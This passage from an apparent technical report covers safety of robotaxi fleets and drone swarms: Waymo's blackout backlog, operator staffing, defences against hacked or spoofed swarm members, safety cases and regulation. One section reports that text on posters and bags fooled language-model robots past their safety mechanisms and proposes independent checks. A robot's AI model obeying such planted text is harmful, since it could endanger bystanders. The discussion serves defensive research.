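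Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it by hand after the rest. Some of the stops were probably ordinary traffic delays, as Waymo points out, so the total overstates the problem at dark junctions. It also doesn't show how long the longest stops lasted.

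The backlog took hours to develop:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights failed |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for help rose well above the usual level, and replies slowed |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended the service and sped up the parking and recall of cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city received the largest number of reports about the cars |

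*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how those stops obstructed emergency crews. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. A third was in the way at the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before requests for help surged, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four and considers its records incomplete.

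The city's figures also show why stopping in the road is a poor fallback in a disaster. The cars needed the most help when emergency crews were busiest and most needed clear streets. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and fire service calls rose by 58% over 24 hours.

Staff at the city's emergency call centre rang Waymo's special hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. Waymo later told a city hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The hotline for clearing stuck cars therefore failed for the same reason that the cars were stuck. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes during an earlier emergency without getting an effective response.

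Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered whether the mobile network might instead have failed, or the cars might have rejected every instruction they received. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage did affect mobile networks. In its own account, Waymo mentions only the backlog, so the network's role remains unclear.

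Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive is then a bad policy, because a car at the back may get permission to move while the cars ahead still block it. Remote staff need to see the whole jam and free the car at the front first.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo says it has installed an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is probably the more valuable change, because it replaces many separate questions with one decision. It also creates a new risk, since a wrong setting would make every car in the region drive too boldly or too cautiously at once. Neither of Waymo's accounts reports a test of the new system in a simulated or real blackout.

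The regulator questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026. There, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of blocked emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stops were confidential, then released the totals three weeks later. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. No ruling on these requests appears to be public.

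### How quickly a help queue can fail

The number of people needed to supervise a fleet depends on how often the machines need help. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need two minutes of help every ten hours, or 600 minutes. The average number of operators busy at any time is

a = 1,000 × 2/600 = 3.3

If a blackout makes each vehicle ask every ten minutes, the same calculation gives 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 operators.

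In ordinary conditions, the company needs a few more people than the average, because requests sometimes come close together. With c operators, the chance that a request has to wait is

P = B/(B + Σ aᵏ/k!), summed from k = 0 to c − 1, where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

This is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing. It assumes that requests arrive at random and take varying times to deal with. For the fleet in the example, it gives:

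| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds |

Six operators can handle three requests a minute, which is enough in normal conditions, but in the blackout the vehicles at first send 100 a minute. Each vehicle drives for about eight minutes between requests, then stops until someone answers. After about six minutes, half the fleet is stationary. In the long run, only 24 vehicles are driving at any time, six are getting help, and 970 are waiting, each for more than five hours.

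Doubling the staff to 12 would still leave about 940 waiting. No company is likely to keep 200 people on call for a rare blackout, so the practical remedy is to reduce requests or have the vehicles wait where they don't block anyone. The example is much worse than what happened in San Francisco, where most cars soon moved on. In its answer to the regulator, Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the real fleet.

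City politicians also asked where those staff work. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Operators there may know the city less well, but a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect their building. Waymo attributes the trouble to the volume of requests. If that is right, a local team of the same size would have had the same queue.

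### One person and many machines

Engineers write 1:N for one person supervising N machines and m:N for a team of m people supervising N machines together. The NASA-sponsored Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, studies how few people can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes the group's work ahead of a March 2026 meeting.

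The group worries about too little work as well as too much, since a person who has had nothing to do for hours may react slowly. One of its teams is developing simulations of how often people have to intervene, so that a company can check its staffing before applying for certification. Others are working on measures of workload and safety, and on how to hand an aircraft from one person to another, for example at landing or after a mechanical failure. These are plans for methods and standards, and the article gives no safe ratio. A single ratio would mean little without the rate of requests in the worst conditions the operator intends to cover.

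A person supervising hundreds of drones when many fail at once needs a display that summarises the group and a few commands that are safe to send to all of it. At the Melbourne show, one pilot commanded 500 drones, helped by a copilot who described himself as "rusty". The pilot had flown more than 30 shows and had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time. That night there were up to ten at once, along with hundreds of position errors, most of them displayed as a separate box for each drone. He tried to bring the worst drones back individually while the whole group was failing.

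The Orlando pilot had no such command, and in Melbourne the available ones stopped working as the wind rose. An operator should therefore prepare a group command for each phase of the flight and state when it expires. For instance, landing might be right while the drones are low over the launch site but wrong a minute later, when they are stacked above a harbour full of boats.

### Design rules and how far anyone has tested them

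| Rule | Case that supports it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the launch if several machines report the same error | Melbourne | The operator has added decision points, but the ATSB reports no trial of them |
| Return machines in stages | Sydney, San Francisco | Skymagic stopped its fleet before returning it, and Waymo recalled cars in waves, but neither was a controlled test |
| Reserve landing or parking space for the whole group | Melbourne, San Francisco | Operators can calculate the space, but none of the three cases included a full-scale drill |
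| Use positioning sources that fail for different reasons | Sydney | Small outdoor tests only |
| Raise an alarm for the group as well as for each machine | Melbourne, San Francisco | Waymo has installed one, without published results |
| Limit the size of the fleet to what the fallback can handle | All three | Calculation only |

A decision point during the launch is easy to add and would probably have prevented most of the losses in Melbourne. The software could keep the group in the launch area if, say, more than five of 500 drones were out of position. The right threshold depends on how many errors occur in an ordinary launch, which operators can find in their records.

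Different positioning sources are harder to provide. Satellite positions alone can be wrong by several metres, so the Melbourne drones relied on corrections from a ground station to reduce the error to centimetres. If Skymagic's drones work in a similar way, a radio fault that blocked the corrections could have left them with errors larger than the gaps between them. A second satellite receiver wouldn't help if it used the same corrections. Cameras or direct measurements between drones might help, but the 100-metre drift in *Swarming Without an Anchor* would be enough to carry a light show over its audience. These methods are therefore suitable for keeping drones apart during a prompt landing, but not for a long hover.

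Space reserved for the machines has to stay usable during the fault that affects them. Waymo's depots lost power in the blackout that stopped its cars, and a depot that can't open its gates or charge vehicles may not be able to take them all. For robotaxis, the team could count the parking places that cars can reach without crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out, and compare that with the number of cars on the road at the busiest hour.

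The resource that runs out first limits the size of the fleet. In the queue example, six operators can keep up with only 30 vehicles when each vehicle needs help every ten minutes. If the blackout setting reduced requests to one per vehicle every five hours, the full 1,000 vehicles would need an average of about seven operators. The company can therefore justify a larger fleet by showing that the setting works, first in simulation and then in an exercise that switches off traffic lights for a few dozen cars on closed roads.

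## Protecting the swarm when a member is hacked or deceived

Fallback plans mostly concern machines that can no longer do their job. A hacked drone may fly perfectly well and send false data, and a drone that receives a false satellite signal may report a wrong position although nobody has touched its software. Its neighbours plan their movements around its reports, so one bad source can endanger all of them. Four cases need separate treatment because they break different guarantees:

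| Case | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| A member sends false data | Separation from that member, because its neighbours' safety filters use its reported position and speed and rely on it to do its share of the braking |
| A false identity joins the group | Room to manoeuvre, because robots make way for a neighbour that isn't there, and any defence that assumes a limited number of bad members |
| Positioning is false or jammed | Separation from the ground, fences and people, and from other members if the errors differ between machines |
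| An update or shared model is compromised | Possibly every guarantee on every machine at once, because the update may change the safety filter itself |

In the first case, the filter works as designed but uses a wrong number. Suppose two drones fly head-on at 5 m/s each, with the braking limits and filter setting from the earlier examples, and one reports itself 10 metres further away than it is. The other drone's filter starts to brake when the reported gap is about 9.5 metres more than the minimum separation. By then the drones are already closer than the minimum.

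### What a signature proves

The usual protection for messages is a digital signature. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Receivers can then reject messages that an outsider has forged or altered. If each message also contains the time and a running number, they can reject messages that an outsider has recorded and sent again.

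A signature identifies the sender of a message but doesn't show that the content is true. A captured drone still has its key, so it can still sign false messages, and a drone with a false satellite position will put a valid signature on the wrong coordinates.

An outsider may also mount a Sybil attack, using one radio to pose as several robots. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that copies of an existing robot's identity all carry that robot's signature, so receivers can treat them as one source. This requires the robots to have keys before they meet, and machines from different rescue services at a disaster may not have them.

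In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) used ordinary Wi-Fi radios to detect false identities in robot groups from the way signals travel. In experiments with quadrotors and ground robots, the method detected over 96% of the false identities.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation*, attached small battery-free tags to a robot. The tags reflect incoming signals in turn, and the strength of each reflection depends on where the sender is. A moving sender therefore produces a sequence of readings that depends on its path. If two supposed robots produce nearly the same sequence, both identities probably belong to one radio. Changing the transmission power doesn't hide this, because the system uses only the relative strengths of the reflections.

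In tests with ground robots, the system detected 97.6% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 5.1% of the legitimate robots. It relies on legitimate robots following different paths, which drones flying in close formation may not do.

Other methods identify the machine itself. *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025) describes two, one that uses tiny manufacturing differences in a drone's hardware and one that uses the size and timing of its data packets. Neither detects when someone has taken over a genuine drone.

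### Averaging without the extremes

Robots often have to agree on a number, such as the height at which they will all fly home. Resilient averaging limits how far a few false values can move the result. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, study a version called W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). At each step, a robot does the following:

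1. It collects the current values of its neighbours.
2. It discards the F highest and the F lowest.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones that remain.

F is the largest number of bad robots that the designer expects among any robot's neighbours. For example, suppose F is 1, a robot's own value is 20 metres, and its neighbours send 19, 20, 21, 22 and 80. An ordinary average of all six values is 30.3 metres. With W-MSR, the robot discards 19 and 80 and averages the other four values to get 20.75 metres.

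The robot doesn't need to identify the bad neighbour, but in this case it discards a good value along with the false one. It would have kept a false value of 21.5, but that could do little harm because it lies between honest values. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the general result that the agreed value stays within the range of the starting values. This protection fails if more than F neighbours are bad. With neighbours at 19, 20, 21, 80 and 80, the robot discards only one of the 80s and moves to 35.25 metres.

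The method also needs enough links between robots. It succeeds if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. For F = 1, that is three outside neighbours. If every robot can hear every other, a swarm needs at least 4F + 1 members to meet the condition, which is five for one bad robot and nine for two. A swarm of eight drones in full contact therefore meets the condition for only one bad member.

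Robots with many links can still fail to agree. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram describe a network of two halves, in which each robot is linked to all the others in its half and to one robot in the other half. With ten robots, each has five neighbours. Suppose one half starts at 10 metres and the other at 20. With F = 1, each robot discards the only value it receives from the other half, so the halves never agree, even though no robot is bad. A robot with only two neighbours discards both values and never changes its own, a failure that *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) also describes.

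Checking the condition is hard for large networks: Zhang, Fata and Sundaram prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast in every case. Moving robots also keep gaining and losing neighbours. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) therefore builds a related condition into the robots' control. A barrier function changes their movements when the network is about to become too sparse. In one simulation, leaders flying in different directions stopped because going further would have broken the condition. A search team using this defence may have to search a smaller area at a time.

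Lee and Panagou also flew eight palm-sized drones, one of which sent random values. In all three scenarios, the honest followers reached the leaders' value, which was the colour of a light. Ceiling cameras supplied the positions, and a ground computer calculated the commands. The flights are good evidence that a moving group can keep enough links. They provide less evidence about safety, because the researchers leave open whether the barrier function is still valid once it also includes collision avoidance.

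False identities weaken resilient averaging because one attacker can count as several robots. In a simulation in *Crowd Vetting* (2020), robots had to agree on a target's position over a network that could handle one bad member but not two false identities. When the robots vetted one another before averaging, they rejected the false identities' influence.

*Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies W-MSR to formation flight in which two drones constantly report a false position. But the method suits only quantities on which the whole group should agree. The drones' positions are supposed to differ, and the most extreme report may come from a drone that really is about to cross another's path. A collision check that discarded extreme values, as W-MSR does, could miss that danger.

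### When every honest robot has the same false position

Suppose a false satellite signal shifts every drone's position by 40 metres, so that a fence 20 metres away appears to be 60 metres away. One drone also has a camera and correctly reports 20 metres. Its neighbours receive values of 60, 60, 61, 59 and 20. With F = 1, resilient averaging discards the 20, which is the only correct value. Adding more drones with the same satellite receiver would add more wrong values. Evidence from a different kind of sensor should therefore count for more than another reading from the same kind.

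| Independent source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured distances between drones | One drone whose position disagrees with the rest | A shift that is the same for all |
| Cameras that match landmarks on the ground | A shared shift | Any shift in darkness, in fog, over open water or with an outdated map |
| Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation | A sudden jump | A slow drift |

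*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses measured distances between drones to check the positions they report. If two drones report positions 30 metres apart but measure a distance of 18 metres, at least one position is wrong. The method converts such differences into a probability that someone is deceiving a drone's receiver. It then estimates the suspect drone's true position from its distances to neighbours whose positions seem reliable.

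This defence is sound when the false signal reaches only part of the group. If the signal moves all the drones 40 metres north, the distances between them don't change, so every check passes. The drones can still avoid one another, but they may all fly into the crowd.

Inertial sensors don't use radio, so false satellite signals can't affect them, but their position errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimated position out by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Such a sensor would still reveal, well within a second, the false drift of 12 m/s that Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated. If satellite positions are normally wrong by up to 1.5 metres, a drift of 0.1 m/s would never stand out from the combined satellite and inertial errors.

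Jamming is easier to notice because the position disappears or its quality drops sharply. The response is the same as for an accidental radio fault, except that switching to a backup channel may not help for long, since an attacker can jam that channel too. If camera and satellite positions differ on several drones at once, treating satellite positioning as lost for the whole group is safer than excluding the drones that reported the difference.

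### Zero trust for drone groups

Zero-trust security assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, so no member gets access merely because it belongs to the group. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* proposes that drones authenticate every contact, check one another's observations and discount the input of a suspect machine before the harm spreads. If a small drone behaved erratically near a crowd, a more capable "mother" drone could take control of it. This might work for a drone with a faulty sensor, but a hacked one may ignore the command. Checking one another's observations is also a form of voting, so it fails if all the drones share the same error.

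A review described in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) identifies continuous verification and microsegmentation as the two main components of zero trust for drones. Microsegmentation divides the network into small zones so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), another review, describes a system that re-authenticates drones every ten seconds from their radio signals. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 100 metres in that time, so the check can shorten an intrusion but can't prevent a collision.

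Wang, Yang and colleagues also judge drones by their behaviour. A manager mixes real tasks with small tests, such as flying quickly to a given point, and measures how late and how accurately each drone arrives. It admits drones that score well, rejects those that score badly and refers doubtful cases to neighbouring drones. Their trust in a drone grows slowly and drops sharply if it misbehaves.

The method assumes that a hacked drone does its tasks badly, perhaps to save energy for a later attack. It would therefore miss a hacked drone that performs well until it attacks, and it might wrongly flag an uncompromised drone with an old battery. The tests also require extra manoeuvres in shared airspace.

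The simulation had 500 drones, a fifth of them hostile insiders. Of the methods compared, the new one had the lowest combined score for delay, energy use and the risk of position errors. But the published results don't include collisions or the share of hostile drones that the method caught.

| Defence | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Detecting false identities from radio signals | Hardware, with quadrotors and ground robots |
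| Resilient averaging in a moving group | Hardware, with eight indoor drones agreeing on a colour |
| Neighbours vetting one another before averaging | Simulation |
| Comparing satellite positions with measured distances, with trust scores | Simulation of 500 drones |
| TII's zero-trust design for a whole swarm | Proposal |

### Updates and shared models

None of the tests in the table involved a compromised update, although an update can reach more machines than any single hacked robot can. The basic protection is again a signature, with each machine installing only software that the developer has signed and refusing older versions with known weaknesses. The signature stops an outsider from altering an update on its way to the fleet, but not someone who has stolen the signing key or changed the program before the developer signed it. A release should therefore need approval from at least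 two people with separate keys.

Staged release limits the damage if a bad update still gets through. Suppose an update gives each drone a 1% chance of misbehaving each day. If ten drones out of 1,000 use it for five days, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 40%. With thirty drones over ten days, it is about 95%. Staging protects better against mistakes than against sabotage, because an attacker can write an update that behaves well until a chosen date, and no trial that ends before then will reveal it.

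During a staged release, drones running the old and new versions share the same space. If the new version brakes later or assigns responsibility for avoiding collisions differently, two drones may collide even though each is working correctly. The team should test the two versions together first or keep them in separate areas.

It also helps to keep the safety filter and stop function on a separate processor, with their own signing key, and never to update them together with the planner. A compromised planner would still have to send its commands through the old filter. This matters even more for a shared AI model, because engineers can't read its numerical weights the way they read a program.

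In the simulation by Wang, Yang and colleagues, repairing every weakness immediately took drones out of service and sharply increased overhead. They instead prioritize weaknesses that lie on many possible attack routes or close to critical equipment.

### Robots that plan with language models

A robot that uses a large AI model to plan or move can be dangerous even when no one attacks it. It may move dangerously while following a harmless-sounding instruction, such as the earlier one to fly to a charging pad by the shortest route. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* attributes this kind of failure to details that instructions leave out, such as distances, motion and contact forces.

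Attackers can also reach the model through a robot's camera. Alt and colleagues cite trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags bypassed language-based safety mechanisms. The text worked in different lighting and from different distances and angles. They mention no trials with groups of robots. In a fleet whose members all run the same model, one poster could mislead every robot that passes it.

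Researchers propose independent checks at several points. A text check can reject instructions with a harmful purpose. Feng and colleagues also recommend checking proposed plans and actions against physical constraints, which they call "action-feasibility alignment". During execution, the run-time assurance described earlier can block unsafe commands. Where possible, the checks should use different sensors from the planner, because a second AI model that sees the same poster may make the same mistake.

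In a group, the plans also have to be compatible. Suppose 12 drones are each told to photograph a statue from the front. Each plan is feasible on its own, but they all end at the same point. A fleet's coordinator can reserve a different position for each drone. In a swarm, the drones have to exchange their plans or rely on their collision filters, which may keep them apart but also keep them from taking the photographs.

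The benchmark results so far come from single robots. IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, gives a simulated robot household tasks during which hazards can arise. According to Alt and colleagues, making the model reason about safety before acting made it safer but substantially less capable. VLALagBench, the 2026 delay benchmark discussed earlier, measured how many tasks individual robot arms completed and didn't test attacks. Neither benchmark can show whether 12 robots with the same model would all make the same mistake, or whether plans that are safe individually would conflict.

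### Shutting out a robot that is still in the air

Disconnecting a suspect drone, as one would a suspect computer, leaves it flying and may cut off its neighbours' only information about where it is. After five seconds, a drone with a top speed of 10 m/s could be anywhere within 50 metres of its last trusted position. That circle covers about 7,850 square metres, roughly the whole area Phillips and colleagues used for their eight-drone test.

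The group will also exclude some honest members. If 20 legitimate robots and one false identity went through the check by Huang and colleagues, at the reported error rates it would reject about one legitimate robot on average and nearly always reject the false identity. About half of those rejected would therefore be honest robots that are physically in the way.

A better rule is to remove a suspect's influence at once but keep tracking it as an object. The suspect loses its vote, its authority to give commands and its ability to pass on software. Its neighbours stop relying on it to brake, which in the head-on example doubles the gap they need from 6.25 to 12.5 metres. They use its reported position only as a reason for more caution, and keep clear of both that position and anywhere their own sensors detect it. A hostile drone could halt the group by reporting positions all over the field,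 so the others should ignore a reported position once their sensors show the space is empty. Drones without such sensors may have to land.

The group also has to decide whether to keep sending its positions to the suspect. A wrongly suspected drone needs them to avoid the others, but an attacker could use them to target the group. For civilian drones flying near people, wrongful exclusion is probably the more common problem, so the group should usually keep sending them. A military operator who expects drones to be captured may reasonably choose to stop.

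## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

A team that has finished its tests and fallback plans has evidence, but an outsider can't easily tell which test supports which claim or what the team has taken for granted. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the two most widely used ways to show this in a diagram. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, list its six elements:

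- A goal is a claim about the system.
- A strategy explains how the team divides a goal into smaller ones.
- A solution is evidence that directly supports a goal, such as a test report.
- Context says how to read a goal, for instance for which site and how many machines.
- An assumption is something the argument needs but doesn't prove.
- A justification explains why a step or threshold is acceptable.

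The team starts with one goal and keeps dividing it until evidence directly supports each of the smallest goals. The notation makes an argument easier to check, but it doesn't make the argument sound. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the claim that a control system is acceptably safe depends on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". A reviewer of that case should spend more time on the hazard list than on the diagram.

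### A case for eight drones

The earlier three-line case for eight drones over a fenced field lacked tests of a failure that affects them all. A fuller version might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The drones do not strike bystanders | Goals 2 to 5 |
| Context | Eight drones with software version 3.2, over this field, in wind below 8 m/s at flight height, with no other aircraft nearby | Wind readings and a check of the airspace |
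| Strategy | Consider each way in which a drone could meet a bystander | The hazard list |
| Goal 2 | Nobody is inside the fence during a flight | Gate records and a search before take-off |
| Goal 3 | A single stray drone lands inside the fence | 200 tests without a failure |
| Goal 4 | If all eight lose satellite positioning together, they land inside the fence | 20 tests without a failure |
| Goal 5 | A drone that loses power falls inside the fence | A calculation that it travels about 20 metres from a height of 20 metres at 10 m/s |
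| Assumption | A drone damaged in a collision loses power and doesn't fly on | None |
| Justification | Flight paths stay 40 metres from the fence, twice the calculated distance, to allow for errors | The loaded flight paths |

Goal 4 has the weakest test evidence. After 200 successful tests with a stray drone, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. After only 20 successful tests in which the whole group lost its position, it could be as high as 14%. Suppose a drone strays once in 20 flights and the group loses its position once in 100. A drone could then cross the fence in up to 0.075% of flights after straying and 0.14% after a shared failure, or about once in 470 flights in total. The shared failure accounts for nearly twice as much of this remaining risk as straying does, even though it is five times rarer.

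This evidence could support a claim about how rarely a drone leaves the field, combined with separate evidence on how likely such a drone is to hit someone. It can't support a claim that the drones never strike bystanders. Eighty more successful tests of the shared failure would reduce the total to about once in 950 flights. Moving the public further back would help regardless of which goal failed.

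No evidence supports the assumption about damaged drones. Before relying on it, the team should run tests over an empty field to see how a drone behaves when a propeller is broken.

### What AERoS adds for groups

AERoS, the process that produced the cloakroom limits, builds an argument like this in stages. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine-learning components that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. AERoS keeps AMLAS's six stages, its argument patterns and its practice of doing the assurance work alongside development, but treats emergence rather than learning as the main source of complexity. The argument patterns are GSN templates that a team fills in with its own evidence, and the completed templates from all six stages make up the safety case.

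The third stage sets rules for the test data. In the cloakroom, testers have to repeat every simulation with failed radios and divide the runs equally among the test environments, so that easy conditions don't dominate the results. They also have to repeat the simulations "a sufficient number of times", but the paper gives no number, so a team has to calculate one from the failure rate it wants to claim.

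In the verification stage, the team chooses a method for each requirement. Simulation or physical tests suit the limit on collisions when wheel motors are faulty, because the physics of a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. A probabilistic model suits the limit on stalled robots, because it can calculate how long robots stay in each state. The team logs the results and notes which requirements have acceptable evidence. The fire-exit rule, which the cloakroom robots later broke, would fail at this stage, and the team would have to change the design.

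In the deployment stage, the team puts the verified behaviour into the real robots and lists the errors it expects from differences between the real site and the tests. It then tries the swarm in realistic scenarios, with a way to shut down the whole group in an emergency. If most of the problems that appear in these trials aren't on the list, the team doesn't yet understand the swarm well enough to put it into service.

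AERoS has had little testing. Abeywickrama and colleagues say it can be used for any kind of swarm, including airborne ones, but they explore it only through the cloakroom example and acknowledge that they have not worked through the entire process. They show the argument pattern for the first stage but no completed safety case. They also leave out robots that learn individually and suggest using AMLAS for those. AERoS is a sensible way to organise the work, but following it is not evidence that a swarm is safe.

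### Oversight after launch

AERoS ends with tests of the integrated swarm, while the framework that Winfield and colleagues proposed in 2025 covers a swarm from the first idea to recycling. Before design begins, the developer presents the concept to a group that might include local residents, council officers, lawyers and regulators, and the group can reject it. Some members later work with the designers to assess the ethical risks, first from the written requirements and again after testing.

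Once the swarm is operating, a governance board oversees it. The members are representatives of the groups consulted earlier, the head of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who chairs the board. The board can require changes, and during a probationary period it monitors the swarm closely through direct access to the operating data. When unexpected behaviour becomes rare, the board can supervise the swarm less closely. After a serious accident, independent investigators report to the board, and the operator must carry out their recommendations before the swarm returns to work under a new probationary period.

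The proposal doesn't say how rare unexpected behaviour has to be. Ninety days without any would still be compatible with an underlying rate of about one event a month. Under the proposal, probation restarts after an accident but not after a software update or an increase in the number of robots. A board could easily add both triggers. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the framework with four fictional swarms, so its effect on safety is unknown. They also say nobody had yet studied accident investigation specifically for swarms.

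### Permission to fly several drones in the United States

Under Part 107, the current US rule for small drones, a person needs an FAA waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. Such a waiver covers a particular operation, such as Titan Protection's security flights with up to four drones per pilot.

The proposed Part 108 rule would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. Operators can't yet rely on the rule, and its final text may differ from the proposal.

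The proposal treats the aircraft and the operation separately. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says that manufacturers would test each design against agreed industry standards. Operators would apply for a permit if the risk is low or a certificate if it is higher. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a permit would limit a company to less densely populated areas and to a certain number of aircraft, such as 100 for package delivery or 25 for agriculture.

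This limit applies to a fleet's size, but not to how its members behave together or how many fleets share the sky. If two delivery companies each fly 100 drones over the same town, each fleet contains 4,950 pairs that could collide. Another 10,000 pairs have one drone from each company, and perhaps neither company's safety case covers them.

The proposal would also change what a person can do in an emergency. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that "flight coordinators" would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than control the drones directly. Operators objected that this effectively rules out manual control. A safety case that relies on a pilot taking manual control as a last resort would then need a different fallback.

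Some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones. A drone operator's safety case might then depend on a pilot spotting a small drone in time. The FAA invited more comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan mentions a later report in which the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

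### European rules and product standards

European operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, for many flights that are too risky for the simplest category. They use the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the risk to people on the ground, and the chance of meeting crewed aircraft to estimate the risk in the air. These two risks together determine how much evidence the operator has to provide. The 2019 edition explicitly left collisions between two drones to a later revision, so a swarm operator should ask the aviation authority how it now treats such collisions.

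Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application and the cell in which it works. UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous product to make a safety case but doesn't set a pass mark for performance.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery includes an assembly of machines arranged and controlled so that they work as an integral whole. A centrally coordinated warehouse fleet might meet that definition, but it is less clear whether a swarm would, because its members have no common controller. The regulation excludes aircraft, so it doesn't cover drones.

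Winfield and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to apply to robot swarms and to class some of them as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a new EU law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

| Rule or standard | Position in early December 2026 | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver | In use | An operation |
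| Part 108 | Proposed | The aircraft design and, separately, the operation, with a limit on fleet size under a permit |
| SORA | In use | An operation |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | One robot (Part 1), or its application and cell (Part 2) |
| UL 4600 | Published | An autonomous product |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | One machine, or an assembly that works as a whole |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed | An AI system |

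In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote that ISO's robot standards cover the safety of individual robots but not safety problems that emerge in a swarm, and that other guidance, including UL 4600, wasn't aimed at swarms either. Judging by the scope of the current texts, this is still largely true of swarms. It is less true of fleets, because the Machinery Regulation may treat a coordinated fleet as one machine and Part 108 would limit fleet sizes. An operation-level assessment such as SORA can also include group hazards if the applicant raises them. But none of these texts appears to set a limit on emergent behaviour or a test for it.

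Work elsewhere also suggests the gap remains. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the NASA-sponsored group on multi-aircraft operations was still identifying regulatory gaps in February 2026. The standards body ASTM was drafting a standard on autonomy in aviation, but it is about how autonomy changes the human operator's role.

A team can therefore meet every rule that applies to its machines and still have no evidence about the group. The team has to write the group-level goals itself, even if the regulator doesn't ask for them.

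### What ends a case's validity

A safety case applies only to the system and conditions in its context. For the eight-drone case, four common changes would have these effects:

| Change | What the team has to reopen | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A software update | Goals 3 and 4, because the landing routine may differ | New landing tests, and tests with old and new versions together if the drones will mix them |
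| Twelve drones instead of eight | Goal 4 and the assumption about damage, because 12 drones need more landing space and form 66 pairs, up from 28 | Tests in which all 12 lose their position at once |
| A new site | Every goal, because the fence, wind, radio conditions and public access all differ | A new survey, followed by repeats of any test that the site could affect |
| Another company's drones nearby | The context, which says that no other aircraft are present | An agreement to stay apart, or tests with both groups |

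The last change, in who else is using the airspace or warehouse floor, is the easiest to miss because it happens outside the operator's own system and no software log will show it. Someone has to check for it before each operation.

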